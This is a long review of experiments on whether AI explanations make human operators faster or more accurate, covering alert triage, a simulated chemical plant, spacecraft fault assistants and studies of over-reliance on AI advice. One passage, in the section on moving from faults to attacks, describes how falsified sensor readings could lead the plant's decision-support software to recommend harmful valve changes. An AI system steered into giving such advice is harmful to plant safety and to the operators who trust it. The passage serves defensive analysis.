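Measuring understanding takes care because people can repeat a reason without grasping it. When asked about a blocked connection to an attacker's server, some analysts copied the alert's name or the tool's output into the answer box. An AI explanation on the screen would make copying even easier. A better test would ask for something the explanation doesn't contain, such as which log entry would prove it wrong.

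Many analysts said that information was missing, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the equipment list, and they had trouble finding it in time. One false alarm involved more than 31,000 logged events, and only two analysts identified its cause. Selecting inputs, as ContextBuddy does, addresses this kind of problem more directly than scoring every input would.

### Measured and claimed time savings

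In the table below, a time saving is "measured" if the study describes how it controlled for order and gives both the average times and their spread, and "claimed" if readers can't check those details. Only ContextBuddy has a measured saving, and its explanations very probably appeared in both conditions. The table also includes CORTEX, the design by Rastogi and colleagues that adjusts explanations to an analyst's role.

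| Study | Participants | What differed | Time per alert | Correct decisions | Does it isolate the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weerts and colleagues, first experiment | 102 students | SHAP or none | Not tested | 61% with, 59% without | Yes, but not on security alerts |
| Weerts and colleagues, second experiment | 57, mostly graduate students | SHAP or none | Timed, no conclusion | No significant difference | Yes, but not on security alerts |
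| Roch and colleagues | 139 with cybersecurity knowledge | Explanations | No saving shown | No improvement in performance | Yes |
| Singh and colleagues | 13, of whom 12 were new to intrusion detection | All inputs or a selection | Measured: 187 s to 142 s | 65.4% to 86.5% | No, it tests the selection |
| Rajhans | 12 analysts, 12 students | Four styles of explanation | 16.7–21.2 s, order balanced, no spread given | 65–82% | Partly, with no unexplained condition |
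| Poinkar and Kazi | 24 analysts | Label, SHAP, counterfactual | Claimed: 47.3 s to 8.2 s | 7.3% gain from adding the counterfactual | Unclear, because the baseline is ambiguous |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Number not given | Basic explanations or CORTEX | Claimed: 4.1 min to 3.3 min | Not reported | No, it also recommends actions |

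## What happens to response times when AI support is tested in control rooms?

The alert-triage experiments measured the time until someone gave a verdict. An operator then has to change something in the plant, and AI support can help them do that sooner. In a simulated chemical plant, it cut the average time to a first action by as much as 203 seconds. But the people with AI support received an early warning, a diagnosis and a recommended action together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the explanation. Experiments on spacecraft faults varied only the explanation. People performed better with it, but the reported results don't show whether they were faster. No published trial appears to have timed control-room operators responding to intrusion alerts that came with explanations.

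### The simulated formaldehyde plant

The most detailed timings come from Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*. They compared two groups from the formaldehyde plant experiment, where some people misread alarms or skipped steps. Both groups had alarm priorities and on-screen procedures, but only one had an AI suggestion box. That group had 25 people and the other had 23, but the timings cover only 21 from each. The participants were mostly students and had no real experience as control-room operators.

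All participants worked through three scenarios. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and participants had to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed. Participants had to switch to a backup that took two minutes to start, and slow a pump in the meantime so that the pressure fell less quickly. In the third, a field operator had to repair a cooling fault on site while the participant dealt with a flood of alarms and tried to keep the reactor from overheating.

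The suggestion box relied on a probabilistic model of the plant, built mainly from physical equations, which forecast the next ten minutes in one-minute steps. The model detected faults by looking for readings that did not fit together. For readings e(1) to e(n), it calculated

conflict = log [ P(e(1)) × … × P(e(n)) / P(e(1), …, e(n)) ].

The top of the fraction is the probability of the readings if they were unrelated, and the bottom is the probability the model assigns to the whole combination. Normal readings tend to occur together, so the bottom is larger and the score is negative. In the first scenario, the nitrogen control was on automatic but the flow was low. The model assigned this combination a low probability, so the score rose above zero. The software then tested possible faults and diagnosed a failed control valve, because assuming that fault brought the score back below zero.

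To choose an action a, the software calculated its expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | readings),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes h, and U is the value of each outcome. An exploding tank might count as a loss of about $1 million. In the first scenario, the best action was to switch to manual control and set the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, which had learned by trial and error in simulation, narrowed this to 5.6. Had its number fallen outside the range, the screen would have shown only the range.

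Participants saw the recommended steps, the suspected fault and its possible consequences. The fault and consequences are a form of explanation, but everyone who saw them also saw the recommended steps. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, a preprint on the same experiment, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) add that the box named the cause before the alarm went off and that its acknowledge button blinked whenever the advice changed. To isolate the effect of the explanation, the researchers would have needed a third group that got the same advice at the same time, with the same blinking button, but without the fault and its consequences.

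### Time to the first and last action

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the experiment, gives the exact start and end points. Timing started when the fault began, not when an alarm appeared. Reaction time ended when the participant switched the affected control from automatic to manual. Response time ended with the last adjustment of the nitrogen valve in the first scenario and with the switch to the backup supply in the second. The table shows the 2024 results as means with standard deviations.

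| Scenario | Measure | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pressure control fails | Reaction time | 276 ± 46 s | 107 ± 131 s | < 0.01 |
| 1. Pressure control fails | Response time | 339 ± 150 s | 259 ± 170 s | 0.07 |
| 2. Nitrogen supply fails | Reaction time | 267 ± 80 s | 63 ± 84 s | < 0.01 |
| 2. Nitrogen supply fails | Response time | 361 ± 103 s | 155 ± 169 s | < 0.01 |
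| 3. Cooling fails | Reaction time | 190 ± 117 s | 117 ± 56 s | 0.14 |
| 3. Cooling fails | Response time | 788 ± 208 s | 680 ± 226 s | 0.08 |

AI support cut reaction time by 61% in the first scenario and 76% in the second. The 38% cut in the third scenario could be due to chance, and so could the differences in response time in the first and third scenarios.

Much of the time saved may have come from the early warning. People without AI had little reason to act until an alarm went off. Their reaction times in the first scenario were close together, as they would be if everyone had waited for the same alarm. With AI, the standard deviation was larger than the mean, so some people must have acted almost at once and others much later. Suppose the alarm came 200 seconds after the fault (neither paper gives the true figure). The average person without AI would then have reacted 76 seconds after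 the alarm, and the average person with AI 93 seconds before it. That would benefit the plant, but a plain "nitrogen flow low" message might have achieved much of the same benefit.

The second scenario fits this account. After their first action, people without AI took another 95 seconds on average to switch to the backup supply, and people with AI took 91. Nearly all of the 207-second reduction in response time therefore came before the first action. In the first scenario, by contrast, people with AI began 169 seconds earlier but finished only 80 seconds earlier, because they spent 152 seconds between their first and last adjustments, compared with 63 for people without AI. They may have been fine-tuning the valve to match the recommended number, or they may have had more time to make corrections.

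In the third scenario, a longer "response time" is probably better. Amazu and colleagues define it there as the time of the last action before the temperature spikes, and also call it survival time. The best possible result is 1,080 seconds, the length of the task. If the 2024 figures use the same definition, people with AI lost control of the temperature 108 seconds sooner on average. The difference was not statistically significant, and it isn't evidence that AI helped them respond faster. In their discussion, Mietkiewicz and colleagues still count response time among the measures on which the AI group did better.

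### Did acting sooner prevent failures?

The 2025 analysis covers 87 people in four groups. The first had neither alarm priorities nor on-screen procedures, the second had alarm priorities, the third also had on-screen procedures instead of paper ones, and the fourth also had the AI box. The third and fourth groups have 21 people each and nearly the same p-values as the two groups in the 2024 paper. They are almost certainly the same people, so the later analysis is not an independent repeat.

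In the first two scenarios, participants set off fewer alarms and brought the pressure back to normal sooner when they had the AI box. In the second, they also set the pump more accurately and avoided more of the serious consequences. In the third, the only significant difference was that participants with AI acknowledged more alarms. The share of participants who failed to stabilise the plant did not change significantly in any scenario.

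Alarm priorities were the only addition that significantly reduced failures, and only in the third scenario (p = 0.034). This result is fragile because Amazu and colleagues ran 31 tests on that pair of groups, enough that one or two would likely look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

They then fitted two statistical models to predict who would succeed. For the third scenario, the two models give different answers about which group did best:

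| Support in the third scenario | Success, Bayesian network | Success, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm priorities, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Alarm priorities, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Alarm priorities, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Alarm priorities, on-screen procedures, AI | 31% | 45% |

The Bayesian network is more believable here. The logistic regression has a single coefficient for the group number, from 1 to 4, so its predictions must rise or fall steadily from the first group to the last unless its other inputs offset this. It can't directly show that the second group did best, as the Bayesian network can. In the Bayesian network, the gap between the two groups with on-screen procedures is only about one person out of 21, which doesn't show that the AI box did harm but does count against the idea that AI support helped much in the hardest scenario.

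Reaction time was a poor predictor of failure. The procedure that prepared data for the Bayesian network found no reaction-time cut-off that separated people who succeeded from people who failed, and the logistic regression's selection step also dropped reaction time. The number of alarms and the choice of scenario were much better predictors. The analysis pooled all three scenarios, so reaction time could still be related to failure within one of them. Anyone who buys a system because it makes operators react faster should also ask how often the plant ended up in a safe state.

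### What participants knew about the plant

The researchers measured situation awareness, a person's grasp of what the process is doing and what it will do next, by interrupting each scenario with three questions about the plant and giving participants a questionnaire afterwards. On the questions asked during the scenarios, people with AI scored significantly lower overall and on the monitoring and intervention parts. They scored slightly lower on planning, but not significantly. The questionnaire showed no significant difference on any of its ten items.

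Mietkiewicz and colleagues give more weight to the live questions than to the questionnaire, which seems right because people can't report what they don't know they missed. In their view, people who work through a procedure take longer but learn more about the situation as they go. They suggest keeping the AI for moments when there is no time for the ordinary procedure. Lower awareness would do the most harm if the AI then failed or gave bad advice, which this experiment did not test.

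The other papers on the experiment report conflicting results on awareness. The preprint by Abbas and colleagues also reports lower awareness in the group with AI, but the abstract of the 2025 journal version by Abbas, Amazu and colleagues reports increased awareness. One possible reason is that the preprint also compares people within the AI group. Those who followed the AI's suggestions more closely had higher awareness scores than those who did not. This could be true even if the AI group as a whole scored lower than the group without AI.

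The experiment's only evidence about explanation and trust comes from two of these comparisons within the AI group. People who found the AI's suggestions easier to understand had higher awareness scores, and people who trusted the AI more reacted faster. These comparisons don't show that clearer suggestions raised awareness or that trust made people faster. Someone who understands the plant well will probably find the suggestions easy to follow, and someone who happens to react quickly and succeeds may come to trust the system.

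Eye-tracking recordings suggest how participants spent some of their time. People with AI mostly looked at the suggestion box and the controls, while people without it looked at the procedures. Those with AI varied in how they used it. Some followed only the written steps, some also used the exact recommended number, some ignored the box in favour of the procedures, and some checked the box against the procedures. One participant who preferred the procedures took longer to react and opened more screens than another who relied on the AI. This comparison of two people is only an illustration, but it shows the kind of delay a careful operator may accept to check the advice.

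The AI had less effect on workload than the 2024 abstract implies. Overall scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ significantly (p = 0.59), though people with AI were less frustrated. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) reports body measurements from 41 participants but no response times. After adjustment for differences before the first critical alarm, pupils were 5–9% smaller in the group with AI. Pulse, skin temperature and the skin's electrical response did not differ significantly. The researchers interpret the smaller pupils as a sign of lower mental load, but pupils may also shrink when people are less engaged, which would fit the lower scores on the live questions.

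### Nuclear plants and power grids

Earlier tests of support systems for nuclear plants also found time savings. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report that in 2012 Hsieh and colleagues tested software that helped graduate students, acting as operators, find the right procedure for an abnormal event. The students decided faster, made fewer errors and had a lower mental workload. In 2022, Kang and Lee tested a system that monitors the plant in an emergency, prioritizes tasks and shows only the most relevant information. It shortened response times and reduced workload compared with traditional procedures.

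Neither study measured situation awareness, so neither could have detected a loss like the one seen in the formaldehyde plant. Both systems also follow fixed rules, which makes them harder to use when the cause of a problem is uncertain. Both tests compared a whole support system with no support, so, like the formaldehyde experiment, they provide little evidence about the effects of explanations.

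Response time is a useful measure for only some power grid work. GridOptions, a tool developed by the Dutch and German grid operator TenneT, looks for ways to reconnect lines at substations that would relieve an overload expected the next day. A planner with hours to decide gains little from saving 30 seconds, and would care more about whether the tool finds a better option and whether its reasons hold up when a colleague questions them. Response time matters more for the most serious breaches, which have a 30-minute limit. AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic, addresses both kinds of work. A grid trial would have to record when the alert appeared, when the operator acted, and whether the grid was back within its limits in time to be useful for judging intrusion alerts.

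### Spacecraft faults, with and without a reason

Like operators in a control room, a spacecraft crew on the way to Mars would have to deal with faults quickly, and they could not rely on mission control for help. Researchers at Texas A&M University developed an assistant for such crews called Daphne-AT, which monitors life-support readings such as oxygen and carbon dioxide, suggests what has gone wrong and gives the procedure for fixing it. They first tested the whole assistant, and then its explanations.

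In *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), 12 people each dealt with five spacecraft faults with a virtual assistant and five without it. With the assistant, they resolved more faults in less time and reported less workload. Their overall situation awareness did not change significantly, although their scores for understanding and for the demands on attention improved. In the first laboratory test, reported in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan et al., 2022), average workload was 46 with the assistant and 66 without it.

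Trained crews did not get the same time saving. Eight four-person crews, which included engineers and pilots, each spent 45 days in HERA, a NASA habitat in Houston that simulates a space mission. Texas A&M Engineering reports that the assistant did not significantly change how long they took to resolve faults. Daniel Selva, who led the research, partly attributed the difference to training and experience, as the crews had more time with the assistant and more chances to practise on different faults. With only 32 people, the test could have been too small to detect a modest saving. Still, experienced operators are more like these crews than like graduate students, so the large savings in the formaldehyde plant may be smaller in a real control room.

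The next experiments kept the AI's advice and varied the explanation. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* that this matters because accurate advice is of no use to a crew that doesn't follow it. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025), 30 people diagnosed faults in two sessions, one in which the AI explained its recommendations and one in which it only gave them. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to an AI with high, medium or low accuracy.

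People performed better when the AI explained its advice, and they reported more trust, more confidence in their answers and better situation awareness. This is the most direct evidence so far that explanations can help people who are already getting advice about a technical fault. In the formaldehyde plant experiment, by contrast, a box of recommendations lowered awareness. Explanations might keep people thinking about the system instead of just carrying out steps. But the two experiments measured awareness differently. Dutta and colleagues used surveys, while the drop in the formaldehyde plant experiment showed up in answers to live questions but not in the questionnaire.

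The experiment measured the number of faults diagnosed correctly and the time to diagnosis, but its abstract combines them as "performance". Explanations take time to read, so people could have diagnosed more faults correctly while taking longer over each one. The performance result therefore doesn't support a claim about speed.

The AI's accuracy affected performance and confidence but had no significant effect on trust. With ten people at each accuracy level, the experiment could have missed a difference. If the finding holds, people trusted a frequently wrong AI about as much as a usually correct one, which would be dangerous for anyone deciding whether to act on an alert.

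Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, compared two levels of explanation. The basic version stated in words how likely a diagnosis was, while the advanced version gave the likelihood as a number and added a detailed justification. Each participant used both versions, on faults with a fairly clear cause and on faults with several plausible causes. Participants performed worse when the cause was uncertain, and the advanced explanations helped most in those cases.

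This matters for intrusion alerts, which often have several plausible causes. It also complicates the demand for short explanations during an alarm, because an operator may be satisfied with one line when the cause is obvious but need much more when it isn't. But the advanced version changed two things at once, so the benefit could have come from the number, the justification or both. The experiment had no session without explanations, and its abstract gives no times.

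### From faults to attacks

In all these tests, a low reading came from a fault in the machine or its instruments. During a cyberattack, the attacker may be choosing what the operator sees, and can then use advice that works well for faults to get the operator to damage the plant.

Suppose that, in the first formaldehyde scenario, an attacker leaves the nitrogen supply alone but falsifies the flow and pressure readings so that both look low. The software would detect the same conflict as before and check it against a set of known faults. That set doesn't include attacks, so the software would probably diagnose a failed control valve again. It could then recommend manual control and a nitrogen flow of 5.6 cubic metres an hour, although the real flow is already at its normal level of about 4. An operator who followed this advice would add unneeded nitrogen to the tank and raise its pressure.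 The explanation would make the advice more convincing, because a failed valve accounts for everything on the screen. An operator as quick as the average participant with AI would make the change less than two minutes after the false readings began.

The software's own checks would not necessarily help against false readings. In the second scenario, it first diagnosed a fault in the control valve, then rechecked the flow after ten seconds and, because it was still low, changed its diagnosis to the main supply. That works if the readings respond to what the operator does. An attacker who kept the flow reading low could lead the software from the first diagnosis to the second, and then to recommend switching to the backup supply, which would also be unnecessary.

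The 2026 experiment on spacecraft faults has the same limitation. The uncertainty there was about which diagnosis was right, and a detailed justification can help with that by showing which readings support each one. When the readings themselves are in doubt, a justification that cites them doesn't help. An operator would need evidence from outside the compromised system, such as a mechanical gauge on the tank or a field operator's report.

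Air traffic controllers can check a warning independently more easily than plant operators can. When software warns that two aircraft will come too close, the controller can compare several sources of position data and ask the pilots by radio. The problem is also well defined, since the required separation is a fixed distance and everyone agrees on what counts as a solution. A plant operator who receives an intrusion alert often has neither advantage. Results on how quickly controllers accept computer advice about aircraft conflicts would therefore probably overestimate how quickly a plant operator could safely act on an alert.

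Unlike failing equipment, an attacker can also choose how large the disturbance is, and has reason to keep it close to the level at which the detector reacts. Narayan and Martin found that LIME and SHAP identified severe spacecraft faults accurately but did worse as the faults became subtler. A trial that uses obvious faults would therefore give operators better explanations than they would get during a careful attack.

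Participants in these experiments also knew that something would go wrong within a session of 15 to 18 minutes, and the preprint by Abbas and colleagues treats the AI's recommended settings as optimal for the experiment. An operator who gets an intrusion alert on an ordinary night shift has good reason to think it is false. Acting on it in 63 seconds might be a mistake, particularly if the recommended action is to disconnect a controller or shut down a unit.

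Some of the findings should still carry over. An attack alert that arrives before the process alarm would give the operator more time to respond, as the early alert did in the formaldehyde plant experiment. A lead of 169 seconds might be enough to call a field operator and get a gauge reading before touching the valve. Participants in the experiment used the lead to act sooner, which was right for a genuine fault. For a possible attack, the first recommended step may need to be a check instead, and a trial would have to count the time spent checking as part of a good response.

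The third scenario is the closest to an attack. The obvious fix did not work, alarms came in faster than people could handle them, and only someone outside the control room could solve the underlying problem. The AI first recommended adjusting the cooling water by hand, which also failed, and then told participants to call the supervisor. This was also the scenario in which AI support made no significant difference to reaction time or to the share of people who kept the reactor safe.

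## When do explanations lead people to accept wrong alerts?

Acting quickly on an alert only helps if the alert is right, so a good explanation should make people more willing to accept correct alerts and less willing to accept wrong ones. In several experiments, however, explanations made people more willing to accept the system's advice whether it was right or wrong. Average accuracy can then rise because the system is usually right, even though people catch fewer of its mistakes.

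### Intrusion alerts from drones

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with alerts from a detector that combines a drone's network traffic with its flight data. In three equal groups, 57 people with some experience of AI audited the same 20 alerts after the event. The first group saw only the detector's verdict. The second also had a dashboard with SHAP attributions, counterfactuals, charts of each input's general effect, and a tool for testing how changing an input affected the verdict. The third could get the same information by asking a language model, which replied in sentences.

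The researchers chose the alerts so that the verdict was right on 14 and wrong on six. They made the detector's stated confidence unreliable, so some wrong verdicts had high stated confidence. They recorded each person's decision before and after using the interface.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversational interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with the detector | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
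| Switched to the detector's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the detector was wrong | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Both interfaces raised accuracy, but someone who accepted all 20 verdicts would have scored 0.70. The dashboard group beat that score by less than one alert out of 20, and the conversational group beat it by a fifth of an alert. People without explanations scored below 0.70 because they rejected too many correct verdicts.

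The last row is a measure of appropriate self-reliance, called RSR. It covers only the alerts on which a person's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong:

RSR = (right first answers that the person kept) / (all right first answers that the AI contradicted).

A score of 1 means that the person never gave up a right answer because of wrong advice. The conversational group scored 0.11, so its members gave up a right answer about nine times out of ten when the advice was wrong. Their average trust rating was almost the same as the dashboard group's (4.23 compared with 4.20), so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the difference.

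The dashboard looks less harmful on the other averages. If participants could only accept or reject each verdict, the agreement and accuracy figures imply that people without explanations accepted about 10.6 of the 14 right verdicts and 4.2 of the six wrong ones. Dashboard users accepted 13 right verdicts and the same 4.2 wrong ones, while users of the conversational interface accepted 13 and 4.8. RSR can look worse because it does not count it as a success when someone first agrees with a wrong verdict but rejects it after reading the explanation.

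RSR is also based on few cases per person, since only six verdicts were wrong, and the scores varied widely. Given that variation among 57 people, the test comparing the three groups should give a statistic of about 10 for RSR, but the paper reports 38. Even 10 would be statistically significant, so the fall in RSR is probably real, though less certain than the paper implies. By the same estimate, the rise in switching to correct advice could be due to chance.

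Suppose that 98 of every 100 alerts in a real queue are false, and that people accept right and wrong verdicts at the rates estimated above. For every 300 alerts, people using the conversational interface would accept about one more genuine alert and about 30 more false ones than people shown the verdict alone. People would probably become more sceptical in such a queue. But anomaly detectors in plants are not usually right, so an interface that mainly increases agreement suits them poorly.

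Nguyen and colleagues report no response times. The conversational interface may have been faster, slower or neither.

### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They describe appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Agreement with the AI can't measure this, because a person who agrees with everything scores perfectly. They judged the effect of the tested designs to be positive in seven cases, negative in five, and absent or unclear in six. Twenty of the experiments used novices.

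Twenty of the experiments also used a two-step procedure like the one in the drone study, in which people decide, see the advice and decide again. Researchers need the first answer to calculate RSR, but asking for it makes people think before they see the advice, which an ordinary alert screen doesn't do. An operator who sees the verdict and its explanation together has no earlier answer to stick to, so these experiments may underestimate over-reliance in practice.

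### Why an explanation can increase over-reliance

People may take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, whatever the explanation contains. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with an AI's help. Some saw counterfactuals that gave a range of values for each feature of the house instead of a single value. When they later chose between the AI's estimate and their own, they picked the AI's more often than people who had seen no explanations, but they were not significantly better at predicting the AI's estimates. Relying on the AI was usually sensible in this task, because people made larger errors on their own. The whole session took an average of 1,485 seconds with these explanations and 1,416 without any, a difference that could be due to chance.

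Fluent text can also hide uncertainty. If two bars in a SHAP chart are almost the same length, the reader can see that the ranking is close, but not from a sentence such as "unusual packet timing triggered this alert". Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is why their conversational group checked less, although they did not test this separately.

Then there is the effort of checking. Someone with a verdict and a plausible reason can finish immediately, whereas checking the reason may take as long as judging the alert from scratch. In rough terms, checking is worthwhile if

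p × L > c,

where p is how likely the person thinks it is that the AI is wrong, L is the cost of accepting a wrong verdict and c is the cost of checking.

An explanation can change both the share of verdicts an analyst expects to be wrong (p) and the time it takes to check one (c). Suppose an analyst thinks that 10% of verdicts are wrong, that accepting a wrong one wastes 600 seconds, and that checking takes 45 seconds. Checking is worthwhile because the expected loss from accepting a verdict unchecked is 60 seconds. Then an explanation cuts the checking time to 30 seconds, but the analyst is impressed by it and now thinks only 4% of verdicts are wrong. The expected loss falls to 24 seconds, which is less than the checking time, so the analyst stops checking, even though checking is faster and the detector is no more accurate.

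### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is a choice that depends on factors such as the effort of checking the AI, rather than a fixed human weakness. Across five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. To isolate the effect of the explanation, the studies showed some participants only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze.

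On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance, although the researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. On the largest, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance, and accuracy rose. The reduction was greater when the explanation was easier to follow. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") contains the same path, but the reader has to trace it on the maze. In another of the studies, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

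This seems to contradict the drone study, but the explanations differ in how easily they reveal a mistake. When the maze AI was wrong, its highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the error. A SHAP chart can look just as orderly for a false alarm as for an attack, because it shows how the model reached its score, not whether the score is right. A display of the tank level next to the inflow would be closer to the maze path, because an operator could see at once whether the readings conflict.

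Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, also found a benefit in a small study of eight sleep-medicine professionals, who marked brief awakenings in overnight recordings. When they used AI help to review their own finished work, their median performance at finding individual events was about 30% better with a transparent system than with one that gave no reasons. Both transparency and the later review added time, and most participants preferred to have help from the start, which was faster. These experts could compare each explanation with the recorded signal. However, one of the two standards used to score them had also been used to train the AI, which favours anyone who agrees with the AI.

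### False trust in language models' explanations

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied how people judge language model answers they can't easily check. They gave high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with the model's answers. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

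The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the model's answer. Each of the others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The researchers define false trust as the share of a person's accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
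|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, and the increase was small, at about four percentage points. Reasoning traces were an improvement, because people accepted more right answers while their acceptance of wrong ones was unchanged. The paper concludes that both kinds of explanation increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but its figures don't support that, because the group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust.

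As the researchers say, the two-sided arguments did best. They were the only addition that clearly improved both figures, though the summary improved both by less. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance. In a two-sided explanation of an intrusion alert, the operator might read that the burst of write commands suggests an attack, but that a scheduled controller update would produce the same commands. The operator can then check whether an update was scheduled, but this kind of explanation takes longer to read, and the study reports no reading times.

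Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to whether the explanations helped. When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. The analysts quoted earlier who said they would accept less accurate output with a relevant explanation could make the same mistake.

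### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is a way of making people think before they see or accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of presenting an AI's advice with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. The simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements. People either had to click to see the advice, answer first and then have the chance to change their answer, or wait 30 seconds for the advice to appear.

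When the AI was wrong, people followed its advice 64% of the time if they saw the advice and explanation immediately, compared with 48% in the forcing versions. They found the right ingredient on those meals 8% of the time with immediate advice and 27% with forcing. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so even with forcing, people did worse with wrong advice than with no help. The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it can't show how much of the harm came from the explanation.

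Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. People identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. Over 100 decisions, the 30-second wait would add 50 minutes and produce about one more correct answer, a gain that could be due to chance. An operator with two minutes to close a valve would spend a quarter of that time waiting.

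If the AI were wrong more often, for example half the time, the same estimated rates imply that people would be correct 47% of the time with forcing and 40% without it. Forcing is therefore more useful for alerts that are often false, provided there is time for it.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The methods were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

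### The effect of time pressure

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) measured the drawbacks of forcing when people are in a hurry. Its 316 participants solved logic puzzles about prescribing medicine to imaginary aliens. Half worked with an on-screen countdown that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. The best medicine earned one point, and a correct but inferior one earned half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Each recommendation came with a short reason that was easy to check. Over-reliance here means giving the AI's answer when it was inferior or wrong.

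| | Time per puzzle | Average score | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countdown, no AI | 86 s | 0.66 | – |
| No countdown, advice first | 76 s | 0.77 | 41% |
| No countdown, own answer first | 79 s | 0.79 | 36% |
| Countdown, no AI | 44 s | 0.51 | – |
| Countdown, advice first | 41 s | 0.74 | 59% |
| Countdown, own answer first | 55 s | 0.76 | 44% |

Without the countdown, whether people saw the advice before or after answering made little difference. With the countdown, answering before seeing the advice took 14 seconds longer and cut over-reliance by 15 percentage points. The average score rose by only 0.02, which was not statistically significant. Half of the AI's imperfect recommendations earned half a point, so accepting them did not lower scores much. In a plant, accepting a false instruction to shut down a unit could do much more harm, and the extra 14 seconds might be worthwhile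 if the operator has several minutes.

People under pressure did much better with the AI's advice, scoring 0.74 with it and 0.51 without it in about the same time. But everyone who got a recommendation also got a reason, so this is the effect of the recommendation and reason together. Swaroop and colleagues leave open whether a recommendation alone would help as much.

Making people answer before they saw the AI's advice helped some much more than others. In another group that received a random mix of help, the half who relied most on the AI scored 70% on hard puzzles under pressure when they answered first, compared with 55% when they saw the advice first. The other half scored about the same either way and were faster when they saw the advice first. The analysis was exploratory, but people's tendency to over-rely was fairly stable between the first and second halves of the session. A system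 could in principle require an initial answer only from people who tend to over-rely, and only on difficult alerts.

Working quickly can also become a habit. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the countdown ran in some five-minute blocks but not others. People who had worked with the countdown kept answering quickly after it was removed. If operators behave the same way, drills that reward speed could make them check less on a quiet shift.

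### What the meta-analyses found

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), Haag's meta-analysis of 27 articles on classification tasks, comes closest to isolating the effect of explanations. AI advice with explanations improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support. Compared with the same kind of AI advice without explanations, the improvement was 0.09 standard deviations, based on data from about 7,700 participants. If people's scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, this second improvement is less than one point.

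Even this estimate may be too high, because the gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.15). The gain did not differ significantly between attributions, counterfactuals and examples. Haag analysed accuracy but not decision time, so these results don't show whether explanations make people faster.

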